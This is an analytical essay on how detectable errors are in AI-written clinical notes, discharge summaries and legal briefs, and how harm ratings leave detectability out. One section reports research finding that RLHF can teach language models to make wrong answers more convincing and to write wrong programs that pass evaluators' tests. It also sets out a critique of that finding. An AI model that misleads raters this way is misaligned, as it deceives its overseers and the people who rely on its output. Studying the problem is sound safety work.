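Most risk ratings of AI-written medical text don't cover how hard an error is to notice. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, tested an AI scribe, which listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note, at the University of California, Davis. Physicians checked 356 drafts of their own visits for omissions, invented information, real but misplaced information, and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They found an error rated 4 or 5 in 19 drafts (5.3%).

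The main advantage of this approach is speed, as physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. They did not have to imagine another reader or estimate how often that reader would look at each part of the note. The wording "if nobody corrected it" also keeps severity separate from detection. The scores are still subjective, and Taylor and colleagues warn that other hospitals would need to calibrate them locally.

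The form doesn't capture how easy an error is to notice, as the paper's examples show. Two of the errors with a severity of 4 were a false statement that the patient had diabetes and a failure to record the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. A physician who has just seen the patient would probably notice the false diagnosis, but the omission is harder to spot because it leaves no false sentence. The identical severity scores don't help a hospital decide which of the two errors needs a new safeguard.

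Leaving out detectability can also make the worse of two products look better. Suppose one AI scribe makes ten obvious severe errors in every 1,000 notes, and physicians miss 2% of them. Another makes four well-hidden severe errors, and physicians miss 60%. The second scribe gets the better harm score, but physicians using it miss 2.4 severe errors per 1,000 notes, 12 times as many as the 0.2 they miss with the first.

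Some evaluations include detectability in their harm ratings without naming it. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) asked physicians to suppose that the worse of two summaries went into "the standard clinical workflow", then rate the extent of possible harm (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and its likelihood (low, medium or high). A standard workflow includes people who might catch the error, so a physician might choose "low" either because the error rarely leads to injury or because a colleague would notice it first. The AI summaries scored lower than the experts' summaries on both likelihood of harm (12% against 14%) and extent (16% against 22%), but it is impossible to tell from these scores how much either figure depends on somebody catching the mistake.

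Harm scales also vary in other ways. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reviewers scored each error and each summary as a whole from 0 to 7. In the ten-week study of AI drafts that TechTarget covered, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They rated about 88% of the unedited texts as having no potential for harm and one text as likely to cause moderate harm.

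Combining several errors into one score again raises the problem of doing arithmetic with ordinal numbers. Taylor and colleagues give each of their four error types a score of 1 − (0.2 × severity) and add the scores, so a perfect note gets 4. A note with one error of severity 5 gets 3. A note with three different types of error, each of severity 2, gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.8, so three modest errors count as worse than one that could cause serious and imminent harm. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, calculated their severity-weighted score in linear and exponential forms. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids adding severities by using only the highest one in each answer, and separately reports how many kinds of risk were present.

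That last study uses a language model, guided by written anchors, to score answers meant for patients. Advice to "stop your insulin" scores 5 and advice to try a saline rinse scores 1. *CareGuardAI* (2026) uses two small models, one to rate clinical danger and the other the risk of hallucination, each on five levels. The hallucination rating concerns whether a statement is unsupported or badly reasoned. It is easy to confuse with detectability, which is whether a patient would notice the problem.

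Leaving out detectability matters less for medical chatbots, because patients often have little chance of noticing a medical error. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient with chronic lung disease who can no longer climb the stairs at train stations. A chatbot's advice included regular exercise. An expert marked the answer as a medical risk because such patients should not force themselves into movements that leave them breathless. The advice would sound sensible to most patients. If nearly every error is this hard for the reader to notice, a ranking by harm and frequency will be close to one that also includes detectability. Leaving out detectability is much less safe for a discharge summary, where errors range from an impossible date, which is easy to notice,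 to an allergy error that the reader cannot see.

By contrast, *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies faults in the computer systems that run language models, keeps detectability and drops severity, on the grounds that detectability almost entirely determines severity. That may be true of servers, where an unnoticed fault can go on doing damage, but not of discharge summaries, where a wrong ward name can go unnoticed for years and do almost no harm.

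## Errors a reader can see in the output alone

An error is output-visible if a competent reader who has only the output would recognise it on looking at the right passage. The reader may use general knowledge, such as the order of the months or the usual dose of a drug, but not memories of the particular case, because those are a partial copy of the source. For example, a hospital doctor who remembers halving a patient's bisoprolol dose is checking the summary against the source, even without opening the patient's record.

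*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction. Crowd workers marked problems in paragraphs of news text, some written by language models and the rest by people. Eight of the ten labels covered errors that a worker could recognise without looking anything up. The other two, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", covered passages that a worker could not judge without outside help. Workers used these two labels most often on the human-written paragraphs, so a passage that a reader can't judge is not necessarily wrong.

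### What gives an error away

Self-contradiction usually takes the least knowledge to recognise, although it often doesn't show what the correct version is. One example is a discharge date that falls before the admission date. Another comes from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model answering questions about scientific papers expanded the abbreviation BVI as "Boundary Value Problem". Anyone can see that the last letter doesn't match, but it takes a specialist to know that the right term is "Blade Vortex Interaction".

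Readers need a little more knowledge to notice impossible values. Dou and colleagues cite a price of "over £1,000 ($18,868)", which looks wrong to anyone with a rough idea of the exchange rate. Examples of broken format include a dose with no unit and an answer, found by one of Martin-Boyle's experts, that refers to points A and B without defining them.

The remaining cue is conflict with what the reader already knows. A sentence about "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" is obviously wrong to people who follow the news, but others may not notice the error.

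People's accounts of how they spot errors are of limited use because they can only describe the errors they caught. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had come across any, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

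### One dose, three readers

Suppose the summary lists the man's bisoprolol at 25 mg a day instead of 2.5 mg. A pharmacist who has only the summary will recognise the error, because doses above 10 mg are unusual and 20 mg is about the most anyone takes. A junior doctor might miss it, because 25 mg is a common dose of atenolol and metoprolol, two drugs of the same family. The patient has no reason to find 25 mg odd. He may see that his box of tablets says 2.5 mg, but then he is comparing the summary with another record.

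The same tenfold error is therefore output-visible for the pharmacist, doubtful for the junior doctor and source-dependent for the patient.

Whether a tenfold dose error is visible in the output depends on the drug and the reader. Prednisolone, a steroid, is commonly prescribed at 5 mg a day for long-term treatment and at 50 mg a day for a short course against a severe flare-up. If a summary gives 50 mg instead of 5 mg and doesn't mention why the patient takes it, even a pharmacist may not notice the error. A team that rates "tenfold dose error" as output-visible on its worksheet is assuming a particular drug and reader. The safest assumption is that the reader is the least knowledgeable person who might act on the text without asking anyone else.

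### Visible but missed

Readers can also miss an error that contradicts something they know well. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they often fail to object, though they know the story is about Noah. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false details and told them to watch for errors. One question described the forty-niners as searching for oil instead of gold. The students did better in their own subject but still missed some errors there, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined, so they probably didn't miss the errors by skipping those words.

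Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people noticed distortions, such as a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark, more often when they were more common. If the same is true of AI output, readers will miss a larger share of the obvious mistakes as a tool improves and makes fewer of them.

Length also makes errors harder to notice. A twelve-page summary might record a penicillin allergy on page one and recommend amoxicillin on page nine. A competent reader with both lines in view would see the conflict at once. But if 30% of readers reach page nine and half of those remember the allergy, only 15% will notice. If both lines were on page one, where 90% look and 90% of those notice, 81% would notice.

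Calling an error visible is useful even when 85% of readers miss it, because the label shows which remedies could work. A better page order, or a program that searches the document for contradictions, could expose the amoxicillin error without access to the hospital record. Neither would help with a plausible wrong dose that nothing else in the document contradicts. The label shouldn't decide the detectability score, though.

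*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case of the same problem. A chatbot was asked for a spring trip to Japan with cherry blossom, for a traveller who could go only in mid-May. It suggested three blossom festivals that fell outside those dates, then mentioned at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this.

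### Scientists reading about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied readers with expert knowledge of the subject. They first worked with scientists on their own team to sort the faults in 68 AI answers into 20 types. They then recruited ten more experts with at least ten years of research experience through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each expert chose three of their own papers and asked 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open-weight model, retrieved passages from the papers and wrote the answers.

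In a two-hour session, the ten experts read the answers for the first time and commented aloud on any shortcomings. They then assessed the answers with a list of 34 questions based on the error types. For some of these types, the table shows how many experts reported the error in each part of the session.

| Type of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
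| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The zeros probably mean that the list added nothing, since the experts had already reported those errors unprompted. The experts were good at noticing scientific mistakes. One asked what a diffractive optic is, and the answer explained it by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests.

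Only one of the ten experts set out to check citations. The others who found a false one did so by chance, for example when an expert noticed errors in their own name. Many more experts found invented citation details once they had the list, eight according to the paper's table, though its text mentions only five.

Few people other than the person named can spot a misspelt name from the output alone. Everyone else needs a search to tell an invented reference from a real one. So the list probably helped by getting the experts to check somewhere they had ignored, rather than by making the errors easier to see.

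This was not strictly an output-only test, because the experts remembered their own papers and all of them compared the answers with the text. The list also always came second, so a second reading may explain part of the gain. The study counts experts rather than errors, so it can't show what share of the errors they missed.

### When a wrong answer reads well

Oliveira and colleagues studied what makes readers accept a faulty answer. At the University of Aveiro in Portugal, one researcher collected answers from four chatbots, three others evaluated them and two more analysed the evaluations. Over three rounds, the questions moved from real events to everyday problems and then to things that don't exist, such as a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education".

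The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. They gave mostly positive marks to a travel plan that allowed spare time to reach the departure station but none to get to the meeting after arrival. They also disagreed widely. When they rated the relevance of answers to the travel question, one gave the lowest mark, another the middle mark and the third the highest.

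The example the paper stresses most is less clearly an error. Google's Gemini correctly stated that the UNESCO charter did not exist, then listed changes UNESCO had made in the same field. The analysts considered the list speculative and misleading, and none of the evaluators reported it. But an evaluator could reasonably have taken it as a helpful addition to a correct answer.

The study had only three evaluators, all from one team, so it can suggest an explanation but can't establish it. The evaluators knew the purpose of the experiment, which should have made them more alert, but they also reported an overwhelming workload, which may have made them less alert. Oliveira and colleagues did not vary the style of the answers, so they can't separate the effect of fluency from that of the error itself. A firmer test would put the same error into a polished answer and a clumsy one and compare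 how many readers catch it.

### What training on approval leaves behind

Training may make errors in AI output harder to see. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Training tends to remove errors that raters notice, because those errors lower the score, but not errors that raters miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls positive feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour" and lists answers that are difficult to check for correctness among the resulting problems.

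Suppose a model makes 100 errors and readers notice 50 of them. Training then removes 40 of the noticed errors and none of the others. The model now makes 60 errors and readers notice 10, so the share they catch has fallen from 50% to 17%. Readers still miss 50 errors, so the new model is no more dangerous if people use it in the same way. But a rating of how hard errors are to notice, if measured on the old model, would be far too low for the new one.

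A stronger form of the argument is that training also increases the number of missed errors, because a model can earn a better rating by making a wrong answer more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to notice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models of the time. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

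The kinds of error changed too. Before training, the model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which people easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs had fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so it had no way to check whether an answer was correct. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

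Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. They reran only the question-answering task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

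A reward model that sees an argument without the passage it describes can penalise the argument for contradicting itself, but it cannot detect a false claim about the story. An AI developer that trains on ratings from people who see only a finished summary would face the same limitation. Raters who have the source and enough time to use it could penalise both kinds of error.

Visible errors can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to approval. Dou and colleagues found fewer factual, common-sense and coherence errors in text from GPT-3 than in text from the smaller GPT-2 models, and OpenAI had trained all of these models only to predict text. A drop in visible errors therefore does not by itself show that raters' blind spots have shaped a model.

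### When the reader is a machine

AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, also have to notice when something they read is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools that six models used, in an experiment with 1,920 trials. Some faults produced an explicit error message, such as one saying that a tool was unavailable. Others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list missing one item.

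The agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so 58.8% overstates how often they recognised the planted fault. A language model scored the trials from what the agents wrote, and it agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of a sample.

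The parallel with human readers is loose, because an error message reports the fault, while a mistake in a discharge summary comes with no such notice. The plausible wrong values also varied in how easy they were to detect. An agent could use information it already had to recognise that a fuel level above the tank's capacity was wrong, but a modest change to an ordinary number might leave no clue.

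Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Detection of the plausible wrong values hardly changed, at 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Unlike the list that helped the NASA experts, the instruction did not specify what kinds of fault to look for.

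## Errors that show only against the source

Expert knowledge helps little with a source-dependent error, because the false statement is plausible and can be caught only by checking it against the source. If a discharge summary lists the man with pneumonia as taking 5 mg of bisoprolol a day, even a cardiologist can't tell from the summary alone that he takes 2.5 mg.

### The forms it takes

A plausible substitution replaces a correct detail with a wrong one of the same kind, as with the bisoprolol dose. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* gives another example, from the home monitoring of people with dementia. One patient's systolic blood pressure reached 188 mmHg at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55, but the AI summary gave a peak of 150, between 13:00 and 13:30. A doctor who read the summary would know the pressure had been high, but would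 think the rise was mild and brief, and might look for its cause at the wrong time of day.

An unsupported addition is a statement in the AI's answer that nothing in the source supports. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools that search a database of legal documents and write an answer from what they find. One of them, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, attributed a rule about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules.

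An overstated inference is based on real data but goes beyond what the data support. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of the symptoms, medicines and measurements that patients had entered in a cancer-care app. They checked by hand the 23 summaries that an AI judge had marked down for straying from the data. Some described symptoms as improving or resolved, or patients as not taking their medicines, without enough evidence. If a patient logs nausea on Monday and nothing afterwards, the nausea may have resolved, or the patient may have felt too ill to open the app.

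A wrong attribution credits a real statement to the wrong person. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. A lawyer who searched the opinion for the statement would find it almost word for word, so a hurried check would seem to confirm the attribution.

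A real citation may not support the claim attached to it. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded". They give the invented example of an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. Most American lawyers would notice that error without opening the case, but few could do so if the case were obscure. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report in *Who Checks the Citations?* that AI tools have begun to cite more obscure cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited in legal drafts had been cited over 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o.

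### Contradicting the source and looking wrong

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. This division describes how the output relates to the source. Whether an error is visible depends instead on how the output fits together and what the reader already knows. All four combinations occur:

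| | Visible in the output | Visible only against the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradicts the source (intrinsic)** | Discharge on 9 March after admission on 14 March | Blood pressure "within normal limits" on a day when it reached 177 mmHg |
| **Not in the source (extrinsic)** | A Nebraska court reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law | A cancer patient not taking prescribed medicines, inferred without evidence |

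Westlaw's tool also produced an answer in which a Nebraska court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. An American lawyer would see the mistake at once, because state courts can't do that. The Nebraska opinion did not cite the case it had supposedly reversed.

Other classifications also leave out how visible an error is to the reader. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) lists the error types that physicians used in the *MedVAL* reader study, including fabricated claims, misleading justifications and overstated intensity. These labels help a developer work out what went wrong, but an error of any of these types could be obvious or impossible to see.

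Checking time depends on whether a summary contradicts its source (intrinsic) or adds to it (extrinsic). A single passage is enough to show a contradiction, but a reader has to go through the whole source to be sure that nothing in it supports an addition. If one of a record's ten entries contradicts the summary, and it is equally likely to be any of them, somebody reading in order will find it after reading 5.5 entries on average. To rule out support for an addition, the same reader must read all ten. Even an unsupported addition may be true. For example, a summary might explain that bisoprolol slows the heart, which is correct even if the hospital record never mentions it.

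### A plausible reason for a higher dose

An AI summary of a family doctor's records described a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". Nothing in the phrase would make a doctor question it, because doctors often raise the dose of a diabetes drug when a patient's blood sugar has got worse.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors in English general practice wrote 70 simulated patient records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and a doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words. Other doctors then rated the summaries against the full record, without knowing whether GPT-4 or a doctor had written them.

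The full record gave a different reason for the increase. The doctor had raised the metformin dose because the patient had tolerated 500 mg. Doctors commonly start metformin at a low dose and raise it if it doesn't upset the patient's stomach, so this was probably a planned step. Nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, so there was no new result to show that control had worsened. A doctor who relied on the summary might add a second drug before knowing whether metformin was working.

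The phrase is intrinsic in that its stated reason contradicts the record, and extrinsic in that the record neither shows nor rules out worsening control. Both problems can be found only by checking the source, so the distinction would not have helped anyone notice the error.

The raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and called only this one a hallucination. They also found 12 in the doctors' summaries, so human writers make errors of this kind too.

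The summary that called blood pressure normal is much easier to refute than the error in the diabetes case. A reader with the day's readings open only needs to see that 177 mmHg is above the study's upper limit of 140. The diabetes error is a wrong reason, which can't be checked against a fixed limit, so the reader has to find the right consultation and understand why the doctor acted.

### How hard the source is to reach

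A statement is easiest to check when one click opens the passage behind it. Even then, Magesh and colleagues point out, a lawyer must read and understand the case, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Some answers have no link to the source. In numerous instances, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the claims most likely to be false harder to check.

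Searching a long record takes far more effort. The doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study needed a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb one simulated record before summarising it, over 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment. The longest legal brief that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. Checking can also cost money. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all, and commercial providers may charge up to $100 for a search. In Canada, where one free database covers all the courts, a tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

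A source may also disappear, which makes the same error much harder to detect. If a clinic deletes the recording of a visit once the AI scribe's note is ready, only the doctor and the patient can check the note, and only from memory. A colleague who opens the note six months later has nothing to compare it with.

Errors already in the source are the hardest to catch by comparing a summary with it. Suppose a ward team halved a patient's bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg but forgot to update the hospital record. The AI summary would copy the old dose, and even a careful reader would find that it matched the record. Finding the mistake would require an independent source, such as the label on the patient's tablets.

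Legal sources can go out of date in the same way. LexisNexis's tool answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that described the old standard and had never been overturned. Most American lawyers would know about such a famous change, but if a little-known ruling had changed the law, a lawyer who followed the link could become more confident in the wrong answer.

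An incomplete source causes false alarms. Clinicians in Ahmad and colleagues' study marked down some summaries for dosing errors, but the model had never received the medication data they expected to see. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

The illustrative five-point scale gives a 4 or a 5 to every error that a reader can notice only by checking the hospital record, whether the record is one click away or in an archive. A team that uses such a scale should therefore write down how the reader would get to the source.

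### When a check is worth the effort

A simple cost argument predicts that people will verify a statement when the expected loss from skipping the check exceeds the effort of making it:

p × d × L > C

A check is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss in minutes if nobody corrects it, and C is the number of minutes the check takes. Suppose a doctor believes that 2% of the doses in AI summaries are wrong, that a check would reveal 90% of these errors, and that each uncorrected error does as much damage as losing 200 minutes. Checking one dose is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6 minutes, which justifies a half-minute check but not a seven-minute search.

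Reading the record would be worth 18 minutes if it could verify five doses at once, but a doctor who reads the whole record has little use for a summary. Magesh and colleagues describe the same dilemma for lawyers, who can either verify every proposition by hand and lose the time the tool was meant to save, or accept risks they can't measure.

A sensible reader can still check too little, because readers can only estimate p, and their estimates leave out the source-dependent errors they miss. If the doctor notices only one wrong dose in ten, the estimate of p falls from 2% to 0.2%, and a check seems to be worth only 0.36 minutes instead of its true value of 3.6 minutes. Even the half-minute check then looks like a waste of time.

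The person who has to check for an error may also not be the one it harms. A doctor has to take the time to check a dose, but the patient is harmed if it is wrong. In a lawsuit, the other side gains from finding a false citation, so somebody usually has a reason to look, whereas nobody has a similar reason to check a discharge summary closely.

Verifying a whole document can take much longer than these examples suggest. The healthcare AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced a pilot study in 2024 in which GPT-4o and Llama-3 each wrote 500-word summaries of 50 detailed medical notes. Clinical Trials Arena reported that a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary. At that rate, labelling all 100 would take about 153 hours.

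Labelling errors for research takes longer than a routine check because the clinician has to find and classify every one. Even so, the human experts missed some hallucinations that Mendel's own detection software found, though the software also tended to overestimate how many there were.

### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. An invented case is source-dependent because its name and number can look normal, but it is easy to expose. A lawyer who looks it up in a complete database will find nothing, or a different case. A real case that the filing misdescribes will appear in the database, so someone has to read the case to find the error. Charlotin's database of such filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and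 seven misrepresented cases in *Mata*.

Magesh and colleagues argue that misdescribed cases are potentially more dangerous than invented ones because they are harder to spot. In spring 2024, they asked legal research tools 202 questions. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave answers that were false or cited sources that didn't support them for more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for a third. Several of the Westlaw tool's answers gave the opposite of what the court had decided. The questions were deliberately challenging, so these are not error rates for everyday use.

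Newer tools are more accurate. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialist products, none of them from Westlaw or LexisNexis, with lawyers on 200 research questions. The AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But an accuracy score doesn't measure how easily a lawyer would notice the remaining errors.

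Some of those errors still reach judges. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, a defence lawyer admitted that his briefs contained false material from CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer AI product. The authorities were real, but three quotations did not appear in them, and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. According to the opinion, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges first became suspicious because of the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", rather than its legal argument.

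A careless correction can make an error harder to find. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, opposing counsel pointed out fabricated quotations in an AI-assisted brief. The lawyer responsible then "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the false account of the law, according to the judge's order (Delaware Courts, 2026). A reader can expose a false quotation by searching for the exact words, but once the quotation marks are gone, the reader has to understand the whole opinion to show that it doesn't support the claim.

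Liu and colleagues measured how well AI checkers handle these differences. They planted errors in excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and added some misstatements that language models had produced. The best checker at finding errors was GPT-5 with access to legal databases and web search:

| Error in the citation | What exposes it | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
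| Invented case | Looking up the citation | Over 80% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | Searching the opinion for the exact words | 95.2% |
| Misstated content | Reading the opinion and comparing | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | Opening a copy with the official page numbers | 52.8% |

False quotations were easier to find than misstated content, probably because the checker only had to match words. Wrong page numbers were hard to find, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer would also have to spend time checking many false alarms.

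Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page, so access to the source was not a problem. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, even if it didn't support the claim.

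A wrong page is often a milder error than a false account of the law, since the support may be a few pages away. Still, the result shows that a checker can miss the mismatch even with the source open. Of the models, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions (60.6%), but it also flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. If 5% of citations had the wrong page, only about one in twelve of its flags would be correct.

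Legal analysts did well on a small sample of the same material. Verma gave three analysts with litigation experience 23 citations from each dataset, some valid and some altered. Without seeing the intended labels, they agreed with them for an average of 88% of the citations from court opinions and 84% of those from briefs, and agreement stayed high for every type of alteration. But these figures count valid citations as well as errors. Verma also asked the analysts to judge every citation, so the figures can't be used as a detectability score, which has to account for readers who never check.

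## Errors of omission

A reader who doubts a dose or a citation has a statement to compare with the source. An omission gives the reader nothing to doubt. The discharge summary for the man with pneumonia leaves out his penicillin allergy, and no sentence in it is false as a result. (Research on automation uses "omission error" for something else, a user's failure to act because an automated system raised no alert.)

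### Recall and recognition

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) suggests why omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. A clinician can catch a wrong statement by recognising a problem in the text on the screen, but to catch an omission, they have to recall a detail of the visit without any help from the text and then realise that the note doesn't contain it. Recall is likely to be harder if the clinician has seen several other patients since the visit.

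The study compared two commercial AI scribes. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud and researchers read the patient's, and the scribes drafted notes from the audio. The residents then reviewed 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, of which 88 (69%) were omissions.

The study counted errors and did not test the recall-and-recognition account. The residents' review was the only search for errors, so the share of each type they missed is unknown. If omissions are harder to find, the residents probably missed a larger share of them than of other errors, which would put the true share of omissions above 69%. The residents had also just acted out the visit, so they were better placed to recall it than a doctor at the end of a busy clinic.

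Some evidence suggests that omissions are not always harder to notice than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a separate experiment by Biro's group, in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians who know they are reviewing a note may look for gaps more than ordinary readers do, so the result may not apply to ordinary readers. But it is a good reason not to give every omission the highest detectability score automatically.

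### What could prompt the reader

How hard an omission is to notice depends on what might make the reader think of the missing item. The three main possibilities are an empty field where the reader expects an entry, the reader's own memory of the event, and the record alone.

The summary in the example has no heading for allergies. If the hospital's template had one and the language model left the space under it blank, the family doctor could see that an entry was missing. The doctor would still have to ring the ward to find out what belongs there, so the omission would score 4 on the illustrative five-point scale.

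A wrong entry is worse than a blank one because it makes the question look settled. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in a test on simulated medication histories, an AI scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers classed this as incorrect content rather than an omission, though the next doctor would be missing the same fact either way. If the pneumonia summary said "no known allergies", the error would be a plausible false statement that a reader could detect only by checking the hospital record.

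A reader who witnessed the event can compare the summary with their memory of it, even if nothing in the summary triggers that memory. Biro's account describes this kind of reader, since a physician who uses a scribe was in the room. The hospital doctor's score of 3 for the missing allergy depends on such a memory. The doctor may have forgotten the rash a week and thirty patients later, though the patient probably still remembers it.

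The family doctor's score is 5 because the doctor has nothing to recall. The same is true of a hospital doctor who signs the summary for a colleague without having met the patient. A doctor who checks every summary for a statement about allergies will still notice that this one has none, just as they would notice an empty field in a template.

A developer can make the note itself flag missing information. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) told a language model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where a consultation transcript had no information. A later prompt also told it always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes between the two versions, but the later prompt included many other changes, so the drop can't be attributed to the allergy instruction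 alone.

### How often omissions are serious

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows on CREOLA, their platform for annotating AI-written notes. Each experiment used 25 primary care transcripts, which made 450 notes in all. Two doctors reviewed each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

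| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences affected | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The rates of 1.47% and 3.45% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of note sentences and the second a share of transcript sentences. The last row allows a direct comparison. An omission was much less likely to be major than a hallucination, but omissions were so common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%.

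These totals combine results from good and bad prompts. One workflow, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 47 major omissions in its 25 notes. A fact that took several sentences to discuss may also count more than once.

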